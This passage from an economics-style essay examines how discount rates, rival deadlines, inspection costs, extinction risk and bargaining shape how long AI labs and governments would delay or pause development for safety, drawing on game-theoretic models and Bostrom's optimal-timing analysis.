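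A patient lab can also slow down alone. Suppose two labs discount at 15 percent and the third at 3 percent, and the contest is the weaker one that explains the racing speed at 15 percent. The patient lab then takes about 27 months instead of 18, which lowers its chance of winning from 33 to 25 percent. Its rivals carry on almost as before, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 69 percent.

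In this model, the most impatient lab determines when the first system arrives, but it doesn't make the others race harder. How much that matters depends on where the danger comes from. Gan adds up the danger from every lab, so one fast lab accounts for only part of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a single fast developer would expose everyone to the full risk. The extended model probably understates the pressure on a patient lab that sees a rival pull ahead, because its labs still can't change speed midway.

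### Trading restraint for money

Because an agreement needs the most impatient lab's consent, that lab has more influence over it. Each lab would like a common rule that slows everyone down until another month of delay would remove no more danger than that lab's own monthly discount rate. A lab at 3 percent would want a takeoff period of 69 months and one at 15 percent would want 48 months, as in the earlier calculations. A lab at 40 percent would want only about 34 months, which would carry a 38 percent chance of catastrophe.

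The lab with the 40 percent discount rate wouldn't insist on its favorite rule, because it would prefer any common rule of up to about 52 months to a race against two patient labs. At 52 months, the chance of catastrophe is about 14 percent. Even a very impatient lab could therefore agree to take almost three times as long as in Gan's race if its rivals had to do the same.

To get a slower rule than that, the patient labs would have to offer the impatient lab something. Different discount rates make this easier. If a lab that discounts at 10 percent pays $1 billion today for a benefit worth $1.2 billion in a year, it gains, because it values that benefit at $1.09 billion now. A lab at 30 percent that takes the money and gives up the later benefit also gains, because it values the benefit at only $0.92 billion. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999)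 shows that players with different discount factors can usually use such trades to reach outcomes that equally patient players could not. *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Fujishige, 2013) adds that a longer horizon widens the range of possible trades.

Many of these trades fail without enforcement. The impatient player takes its reward first, and once only the costs remain, it does better by breaking the deal, even if that ends all cooperation. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many mutually beneficial trades are unsustainable however patient the players are. This is a problem for a deal on AI safety, because the impatient lab would want its money now and would owe its restraint later.

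Paying in installments avoids part of the problem. If a patient lab with a 10 percent discount rate pays an impatient lab with a 30 percent rate at the end of a year of restraint instead of in advance, the payment costs the patient lab 18 percent more in present value. If it pays at the end of each month, the extra cost is 1.4 percent, and the impatient lab never holds more than it has earned. Competitors who paid each other to go slowly would need a government's approval.

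A rival may be too impatient for any threat to deter it. Balanquit (2011), in *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies*, studies this case in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 4 and the other earns nothing. A player whose discount factor is below one third can't be trusted to cooperate, even if cheating once would end cooperation forever.

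In Balanquit's solution, the patient player tolerates some cheating. It always cooperates, while the impatient player may cheat in every odd round as long as it cooperates in every even one. This works if the impatient player's discount factor is at least 0.26 and the patient player's is at least 0.77. If a round lasts four years, the time a cheat might go unnoticed in the earlier example, those values mean discount rates between 32 and 40 percent for the impatient player and below 7 percent for the patient one.

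The impatient player gets most of the benefit. When the discount factors are 0.3 and 0.9, it averages 3.8 per round and the patient player averages 1.4, compared with 1 each if both always cheat. The patient player also can't secure permanent cooperation with a single concession. Balanquit proves that the impatient player would cheat as soon as the period of lasting cooperation began, so the patient player has to keep making concessions. In a race with a catastrophic risk, each concession would be a period of dangerous development, and the first would come before any restraint.

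People do find such trades when cheating isn't tempting. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had 204 people play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a pair could agree on an outcome that gave one player 6 points and the other 1, or fail to agree and get nothing. To create different discount factors, the researchers gave players different chances of continuing to the next round.

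In 93 percent of games between a player with a discount factor of 0.3 and one with 0.9, the impatient player took the 6 points for the first few rounds, usually two or three, and the patient player took them from then on. Even a small difference in discount factors helped players make a plan. Two players at 0.3 both wanted to go first, and a tenth of their conversations ended without a plan. When one of them had 0.4 instead, they made a plan in more than 99 percent of conversations, usually with the less patient player going first.

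The players could talk before each game, and neither could gain in a round by breaking the agreement alone. Two labs might be in a similar position if they are choosing which one releases first while the other tests, but not if each could secretly speed up.

### Who gets the better deal

Impatience is a weakness in bargaining if the deal will be binding. In Ariel Rubinstein's well-known model, two players take turns to propose how to split a sum, and neither gets anything until they agree. Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, build on this model. When player i makes the first offer, its share is

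(1 − δ_j) / (1 − δ_i × δ_j)

where δ_i and δ_j are the two players' discount factors between one offer and the next. The other player accepts because holding out for a better offer would cost it more than it could gain. With a month between offers, a lab that discounts at 10 percent gets about 74 percent of the total against one at 30 percent if it goes first, and 73 percent if it goes second. A lab at 3 percent would get 92 percent against one at 40 percent.

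The impatient player in Balanquit's model does so well because its promises can't be enforced, so the patient player has to keep making cooperation worthwhile for it. In Rubinstein's model, agreements are binding, and the impatient player accepts a small share to get the money sooner. A patient lab therefore has more reason than an impatient one to want outside inspectors and enforceable contracts, apart from any concern about safety.

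Rubinstein's formula also assumes that players lose by waiting because they earn nothing until they agree. AI labs, however, would keep selling and developing their models while negotiating a slowdown. Houba and Wen study negotiations in which players earn income before they agree. If the players' discount rates differ, both may prefer to delay agreement. The impatient player keeps its present income longer and in return accepts worse terms afterwards, which suits the patient player.

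The delay would be more harmful for AI labs than for the players in Houba and Wen's model, who face no disaster while they wait. The delay arises because the model's agreement fixes each player's share permanently. A slowdown agreement that paid the impatient lab more in its first year and less later could give it the early income without prolonging the race.

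## States, leaders and national deadlines

Governments discount the future less than companies do, yet their leaders often talk as if even a short pause in AI development would be ruinous. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to use discount rates of 1.1 to 2.0 percent a year after inflation for decisions such as whether to lease or buy. At those rates, a month's delay reduces the present value of a benefit by less than 0.2 percent. Six months after the guidance appeared, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

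Those low rates don't apply to regulation or public investment, where official US guidance has recently returned to higher rates, which imply less patience. In 2023 the government adopted a default rate of 2 percent for judging regulations (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). An executive order in early 2025 revoked that guidance and restored the 2003 version (EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*), which has agencies calculate at both 3 and 7 percent. The White House office that reviews regulations uses 7 percent to tally costs and savings under the order (OIRA, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). For public investment, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored guidance from 1992, when the default rate fell from 10 to 7 percent (Cordes 2026).

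Britain's Treasury, by contrast, said in September 2026 that it would cut the discount rate for appraising public spending from 3.5 to 3 percent, Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The independent review behind the change, Freeman and Groom's (2026) *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, also recommends a rate of 1.5 percent for projects that insure society against disasters, such as pandemic preparation. These projects pay off most when society is poorest and needs the money most. Testing AI for catastrophic dangers seems to fit that description.

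Delaying a $1 trillion benefit by a month costs $1.2 billion at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, $2.5 billion at 3 percent and $5.6 billion at 7 percent. Even the highest of these costs is little more than half a percent of the benefit.

Discounting can't explain why a government would refuse to wait, even if AI would speed up growth enough to raise the discount rate sharply. Part of a government's discount rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Freeman and Groom calculate this part by multiplying an assumed growth rate of 1.5 percent a year by 1.25. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, this part alone would be 12.5 percent. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard rate for transformational projects, and recommend a full analysis of the effects on people's welfare instead. But even at a rate of 12.5 percent,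 a month's delay would reduce the project's value by only about 1 percent.

### Elections and tenure

Officials use the discount rates in appraisal manuals, but presidents and prime ministers may not. They have to stay in office, which can shorten their time horizons. In William Nordhaus's 1975 model of the political business cycle, a government stimulates the economy before an election because voters see the new jobs before the inflation.

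In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar bias in US disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Safety testing has the same political weakness, since voters don't see the disasters it prevents.

A short horizon doesn't always give a leader a reason to rush. A leader who thinks only about the next election has a reason to rush a new AI system if the credit would come before the vote and most of the danger after it. That reason disappears if the benefits and dangers would both come after the vote.

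Leaders who feel secure may look further ahead. Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that rulers who expect to lose power soon take what they can, while rulers who expect to stay have reason to invest. China abolished the limit on its president's terms in 2018, whereas US voters can elect a president only twice. If Olson is right, a Chinese leader should find a long safety delay easier to accept than a US president would. But Olson was writing about taxation and property, and a secure leader may still race out of fear of another country.

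A long agreement also has to survive changes of leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The US presidents elected in 2028, 2032 and 2036 would all have to keep to the plan.

### How a deadline differs from a high discount rate

A deadline works like the short horizon of a manager who is about to leave, because a project loses almost all its value to the decision-maker if a delay pushes it past the date, but almost none if it still finishes in time.

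Suppose a government could deploy a powerful AI system today and expects its rival to have one in six months. Whoever deploys first gets the whole benefit. The government discounts at 3 percent a year. The table shows how much of the benefit it expects to lose by waiting, depending on when it believes the rival's system will arrive. The last column is for a government that has no rival but discounts at 50 percent.

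| Delay | Rival arrives in exactly six months | Any date from month 2 to month 10, all equally likely | Same chance every month, six months on average | No rival, 50% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16% | 3% |
| Three months | 0.7% | 13% | 40% | 10% |
| Seven months | 100% | 63% | 69% | 21% |

If the government knows the deadline, it loses less than 1 percent of the value by waiting three months and all of it by waiting seven. No single discount rate fits both figures, so an observer who inferred a rate from the government's refusal to wait seven months would wrongly expect it to refuse a one-month delay too.

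Uncertainty about the date makes a short delay riskier but improves the odds for a long one. In the third column, the first month is still safe, but a three-month delay carries a one-in-eight chance of losing the race. The monthly risk also grows as the government waits. If the rival hasn't arrived after five months, there is a one-in-five chance that it will arrive in the sixth. A government that agreed to a long delay at the start may therefore want to end it early.

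If the rival is equally likely to arrive in any month, the government has no fixed deadline. It loses the same fraction of the expected benefit each month, as it would with a continuously compounded discount rate of about 200 percent a year.

These beliefs determine how much testing would have to reduce the risk of disaster to justify a delay. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if the government deploys now, and that either a disaster or second place would leave it with nothing. If the rival could arrive at any time from month 2 to month 10, a month of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 19.8 percent. Three months are worthwhile if they lower it to 7.9 percent. Seven months aren't worthwhile even if they eliminate the risk.

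The result changes if a government that comes second still gets 80 percent of the benefit. Seven months of testing is then worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of disaster to 7 percent. A leader who treats second place as ruin will reject delays that would otherwise be sensible. These calculations leave out the danger from the rival's own system, which matters a great deal in some of the models below.

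### Haste without discounting

Fear of a rival can make states hurry even in a model with no discount rate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are learning about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. Versions that improve its odds of winning also carry a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can use it without risk.

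The payoffs come when the race ends. Winning counts as 0, a disaster as −1, and losing as −e, where e, a number between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the states. These values don't depend on how long the race lasts, so a state without a rival would wait until the technology was safe, however long that took.

Two equally advanced rivals may not wait. If both hold back until they have mastered the technology, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of −e/2. Suppose one of them could deploy a weaker version now, with a chance x of ending the race at once, including a chance d of ending it in disaster. It gains by deploying if

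x × e/2 > d

If x is 50 percent and d is 1 percent, the state deploys early whenever losing would be more than 4 percent as bad as a disaster. The temptation to deploy early doesn't depend on how soon the safe version will be ready, as long as both states are equally likely to finish it first.

Adding only a discount rate to this model could make the states more patient. No outcome is worth more than 0, so a state that discounts the future has a reason to delay the bad outcomes. If winning had a positive value, discounting would also give the states a reason to hurry.

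The state that is behind can be the more reckless one. If enmity is high and its weaker technology has a fair chance of winning, the trailing state deploys before it understands the risks, because it would probably lose by waiting. It may become more careful once it catches up, since it can then get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate, or if the state is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, it holds back. To judge the danger it faces, a leading state therefore has to know both the size of its lead and how badly its rival wants to avoid losing.

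Safety research can make a disaster more likely in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above 20 percent, neither does. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster. Once both states deploy their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

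### What a year's delay can achieve

In Gan's three-lab race, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent but takes 69 months. A government that expects a foreign rival to catch up within a year couldn't accept such a rule. If the rule may delay the labs by at most 12 months, Gan finds that they finish in 30 months with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. That is a reduction of 28 percentage points, compared with 69 without the limit.

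A more patient government would gain nothing here by lowering the labs' discount rate, because the deadline determines the length of the delay. In Gan's model, a 13th month would still cut cumulative hazard by about 0.04, so the best common rule would use the whole year at any discount rate below about 50 percent.

How the labs use the year matters much more. The 47 percent figure assumes that each lab keeps only 5 percent of its computing power in safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a regulator that can direct far more computing power to safety. The regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline stands for a foreign rival, which the model does not include.

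The regulator may be unable to keep both its promises, to limit danger and to limit delay. To meet the limit on danger, safety research has to make the final system almost 60 times less dangerous. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power goes to safety. The labs have 30 months, which is 18 months of normal development plus the 12 months of allowed delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits. If the allowed delay were six months, the minimum would rise to 0.72. Since the actual productivity is unknown, a regulator that allows only a short delay can't be sure that both limits can be met.

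Gan plans to keep both promises by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then developing AI at the usual pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research at first needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. But customers get no AI services until month 30, which would be hard for any company or government to accept.

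Neither calculation includes the danger from the foreign rival's own AI, but *Agreements Have a Clock* does. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either is 80 percent. If the leading country slows down alone at a steady pace, without spending more on safety, it can lower this to 57 percent at best, and more than half of the remaining danger comes from the follower.

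A 12-month pause devoted to safety research would lower the chance to 29 percent. Slowing down only when the monthly hazard gets too high would raise the chance to 97 percent, because the follower catches up just as the systems become most dangerous. Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either finishes. If the danger from the follower continued until the follower also finished, delay would achieve much less.

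### How long an agreement can last

The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs twice as long to catch up, because at first about 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and has to rely on its own research, which is much slower.

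If both countries pause, the gap between their systems stays the same, but the leader's safety margin gradually shrinks because computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and only 5.7 months after two years. A government that planned around the original 12 months could discover the cheating too late.

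Gan uses a simple game to find out when such an agreement would fail. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out and restarts its own program. To deter cheating, inspectors must have about a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. At that chance, the average payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from pausing. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to inspect more often to keep that chance.

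More frequent inspections cost more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it could never begin if they cost twice as much. A country that needs two months to restart its program after finding cheating could rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months.

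Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact month means little. The decline in catch-up time depends less on these choices, because it follows from the growth of computing power. If the follower started with as much computing power as the leader, it could already catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail at once unless inspections were cheaper.

The game leaves out discounting. Gan notes that a cheater who discounts the future would lose less from a late discovery, so inspectors would have to find cheating sooner. Impatience would therefore shorten the agreement. The countries can lengthen it by agreeing to do the same safety research, which makes cooperation worth more to both. In one example, this extends the agreement to 25.5 months. A five-year pause like the AI Futures Project's would need cheaper inspections or larger gains from cooperation than in any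 of these examples.

### Whether the deadline is real

In all these models, the rival's position is a given, but governments have to guess it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. Measured gaps between proprietary AI models and open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese, range from about three to ten months. These comparisons cover only released AI models, and either country may have stronger ones in secret.

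Official statements reveal little about the date. Bessent said that China wouldn't pause, but didn't say when it would overtake the United States. A 2017 plan from China's State Council, or cabinet, aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and a 2025 guideline sets dated targets for how widely its economy uses AI. Neither implies that a country behind in 2030 has lost for good. Public plans may also differ from what Chinese leaders privately intend.

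A country that is overtaken can still win the race. Gan calculates that if the leader paused for 36 months while the follower secretly kept going, the follower would pass the leader during the pause, but the leader would still reach the final goal first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's. The 12-month deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to gain a lasting military advantage. National leaders who talk about winning or losing the race rarely say whether they mean holding a temporary lead or reaching the final goal first.

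The race for the atomic bomb shows how wrong a feared deadline can be. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some concern remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States kept going partly because it mistakenly feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

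Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and gave up the idea of a large program. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, something Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942. In November 1944, Allied investigators seized scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned how far behind Germany was.

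The United States may have been right to hurry in 1942. German chemists in Berlin had discovered the evidence for nuclear fission only four years earlier, and the US government had no reliable information about their work. Even a modest chance of a German bomb could justify a rushed program, because such a bomb would have been a catastrophe. By the end of 1944, the original reason for haste had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan and the growing rivalry with the Soviet Union had given the government new reasons to hurry.

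Governments can also think they have more time than they do. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949.

In the earlier example, either mistake could have serious consequences. A government might think its rival will arrive in six months. If the rival will actually take 12 months, the government believes that a seven-month delay would lose it the race, when the delay would reduce the value of winning by only 1.7 percent. If the rival will actually take two months, the government believes that a three-month delay would reduce that value by 0.7 percent, when it would lose the race.

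A government that doesn't know how close its rival is could use a short delay to find out. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to finish in two months or in 12, and its own safety tests take three months. If it commits to the full tests, it has an even chance of losing the race. But if a month of intelligence work could show which date was right, the government could start testing in the meantime and stop only if the rival was close. Discounting would then reduce the benefit by about half a percent on average, though the government would have to deploy a partly tested system if the rival was close. Allied intelligence took years to establish how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, so a month may be too optimistic without inspectors or an informant inside the rival's program.

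## How the risk of death or disaster adds to impatience

If a government thinks its rival could win in any month, each month of waiting reduces its expected benefit, just as a high discount rate would. Any steady risk of not surviving to collect a payoff has the same effect, whether it comes from illness, bankruptcy, war or another party's AI.

### The effective discount rate

Suppose an actor will receive a payoff in t years if it survives until then, and its hazard of death or ruin is h a year. It survives with probability e^(−ht), so today the payoff is worth this fraction of its full value:

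e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r + h)t)

The actor's effective discount rate is therefore r + h. If r is 3 percent and h is 10 percent, a payoff one year away is worth about 12 percent less than the same payoff today, compared with 3 percent less without the hazard. Economists make a similar adjustment for society. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, the standard approach is to discount the future at a yearly rate to account for the chance that everyone will be dead.

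The hazard belongs in the discount rate only if waiting doesn't change it. A danger that the developer can reduce by testing is a reason to wait. If H is the cumulative hazard that testing can reduce and h is the background hazard that continues regardless, a delay of D years pays when

H − H′ ≥ (r + h)D

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a month of testing must cut H by 0.0025 to be worth the delay if there is no background hazard, and by 0.011 if the background hazard is 10 percent a year. Two developers could therefore agree that AI is very dangerous and still disagree about waiting. A developer that thinks the danger comes from its own untested model has reason to wait, because a month of testing could remove much of that danger. A developer that thinks the danger comes from models it doesn't control has reason to launch sooner, so it can earn money before one of them causes a disaster.

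Both kinds of danger are present in Gan's model of a lab that pauses development. The systems it already uses stay dangerous during the pause, while safety research reduces the danger still to come. Another month of pause makes a catastrophe less likely if

safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still

At the start of the 18-month takeoff period, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002. With the usual amount of safety research, the right side becomes larger after 15.9 months, because by then the current system is very dangerous and little hazard lies ahead. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

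### Why fear of extinction could discourage prevention

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to believe in a risk of human extinction become less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, people discount the future only because, in each period, each person has a constant chance m of dying and humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct.

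A selfish person discounts for both the risk of extinction, M, and the risk of individual death, m, because either would end their life. Their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only for extinction, provided births replace deaths so that the family stays the same size. A descendant can then enjoy a later benefit even if the person who saved for it has died, but extinction would kill the descendants too. This person's discount factor is therefore 1 − M.

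Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which one birth doesn't fully make up for one death because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The table shows how much value a benefit loses for each year of waiting, assuming a child carries half of a parent's genes.

| Whose benefit counts | 2% death risk, 1% extinction risk | 3% death risk, 1% extinction risk | 2% death risk, 2% extinction risk |
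|---|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| A family of constant size | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| A genetic lineage | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

An extra percentage point of extinction risk adds about one percentage point to everyone's discount rate, however much they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater fear of extinction would make people focus more on the present and invest less in prevention, which would make extinction even more likely.

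The effect depends on how much risk people believe they face and on their not knowing when extinction would come. If everyone knew the exact date, M would drop out of the discount rate, and the date would work like a deadline. Growiec and Prettner think politicians currently act as if M were close to zero. If so, the paradox can't explain why governments spend so little on prevention today, only why they might not spend much more once they accept the danger.

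They allow one exception, since people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk. But every preventive measure is meant to lower the risk, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter. To see when it does, suppose people enjoy the same benefits every year until extinction and discount at 2 percent a year for other reasons. Their future is then worth 1/(0.02 + M) years of present benefits. The table shows how many years' worth of benefits they would give up for a measure that immediately and permanently lowers M.

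| Extinction risk a year | Measure cuts the risk by 0.1 points | Measure halves the risk | Measure removes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 6.0 | 41.7 |

The paradox holds in the first column of results, where the measure removes a small, fixed amount of risk and people expect to die from the remaining risk anyway. It does not hold in the last column, where greater danger makes prevention far more valuable. If the measure halves the risk, its value rises with the danger until M reaches about 2.8 percent, then slowly falls.

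Slow measures lose more value than quick ones from this added impatience. A measure that took ten years to remove the risk would be worth a little over 12 years of benefits whether M was 1 or 10 percent, because at 10 percent humanity would probably not last long enough to use it. Fear of extinction could therefore weaken support for decade-long safety research without weakening support for a month of effective tests.

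Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. People evidently will pay for prevention when the danger is close and they expect the measures to work.

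### Choosing when to operate

Waiting for safer AI also leads to more deaths from disease if AI could provide cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient could die in surgery, but could also die while waiting for a better surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, or about five million in a month, and an earlier launch might have prevented some of those deaths.

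Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. They have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5 percent risk of death each year. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's risk to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below 97 percent.

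Waiting is often better than either, because safety research makes the launch less risky. Let the risk fall at a rate g, and let m and m′ be the hazards of death before and after a successful launch. If life is equally good before and after, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m − m′) / (m + r + g)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Without discounting, people should wait 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19 percent. If the risk started at 5 percent, they should launch at once.

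Discounting can move the date earlier or later. The table shows the best wait in years, again starting from a 50 percent risk. Bostrom reports the waits of 9.4, 11.3 and 6.7 years, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Discount rate a year | Life after launch is as good as now | Life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 16.6 | 3.2 |

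If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of its benefit comes many decades from now, while a failed launch would take away the years just ahead. Impatient people care more about the near years, so they wait longer to launch. If superintelligence also makes life much better, that benefit starts on the day of launch, and impatient people want it sooner. At this rate of safety progress, impatience begins to shorten the wait when life after launch is about 23 percent better than before. A company whose new product would earn money as soon as it is released is in much the same position as people who expect a better life at once.

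The best waits are shorter if safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 percent for the next year and more slowly after that. With a 3 percent discount rate, some risk aversion and a doubled quality of life, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent. If people's death rate doubled during the pause, perhaps because weaker AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the 1.3-year pause would shrink to 6.6 months. Bostrom therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and being ready to pause before full deployment, though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

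### Future generations and the right to decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this whole approach in *Full speed ahead!*, arguing that it leaves out future generations and much of what living people want. Many people care about humanity's future, and few would trade a large chance of everyone's death for a chance to live a thousand years. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics but thinks it deserves study as part of a wider one.

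The best wait can be much longer when a model counts only humanity's survival. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a successful launch ends all other extinction risks, so the best time to launch is when further delay would add as much risk from those other sources as it would remove from the launch. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes almost 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's case. Ordinary deaths shorten the wait in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's, where births replace the people who die, as in Growiec and Prettner's family of constant size.

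Binder doesn't discount the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, humanity in this model would launch after only seven and a half years, at a risk of about 23 percent. Counting future generations therefore makes little difference if the decision-maker discounts their lives at an ordinary rate.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit says the surgery comparison gives a planner a decision that belongs to the patient. Bostrom answers that working out the tradeoffs can inform a choice without settling who should make it.

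A calculation for the average person hides a conflict between people with different life expectancies. With no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to wait less than four months. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch. No single date suits everyone, so deciding when to launch also requires settling who gets to decide.

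Other critics suggested investing in longevity research instead. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. It would lower the effective discount rate by reducing the hazard that people face while they wait.

### When a rival is reckless

A careful AI developer may think that its rival could cause a disaster at any time. If it puts that hazard at 10 percent a year and its own discount rate is also 10 percent, its effective discount rate is 20 percent. The safety gain needed to justify a month's delay then doubles from 0.0083 to 0.0167. If the developer thought its own model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, it would wait a month for a test that removed all of that risk if the rival were harmless, but not if the rival posed a 10 percent annual hazard.

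This reasoning applies to a developer that wants to earn its profits before a disaster. A developer that cares only about preventing one has no reason to hurry unless releasing its own system would stop the rival or protect people from the rival's system.

The danger from the rival can also be a reason to wait if the careful developer's delay reduces it. Suppose the danger would last two more years, for a cumulative hazard of 0.20. If the careful developer spends a month on safety research and publishes a method that cuts the rival's hazard by 5 percent, the method removes 0.01 of cumulative hazard. That is more than the 0.0083 that the rival's danger added to the required safety gain.

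However, sharing safety methods can backfire, as safety research can in Stafford and colleagues' model. Binder notes that a government threatened by nuclear war faces a higher background risk than humanity does, so it will accept a riskier launch. If it put its own risk of destruction at 1 percent a year, it would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9 percent. If a published technique cut that risk from 12 to 5 percent, the government would launch, although humanity would be safer if it waited.

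In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month pause by the leader for safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. This cuts cumulative hazard by an average of about 0.11 a month, more than eight times what a 15 percent discount rate alone would require to justify the delay. If both countries pause, the chance falls to 6.7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, a pause by the leader alone lowers the chance less, from 87 to 49 percent.

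Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a matter of months.
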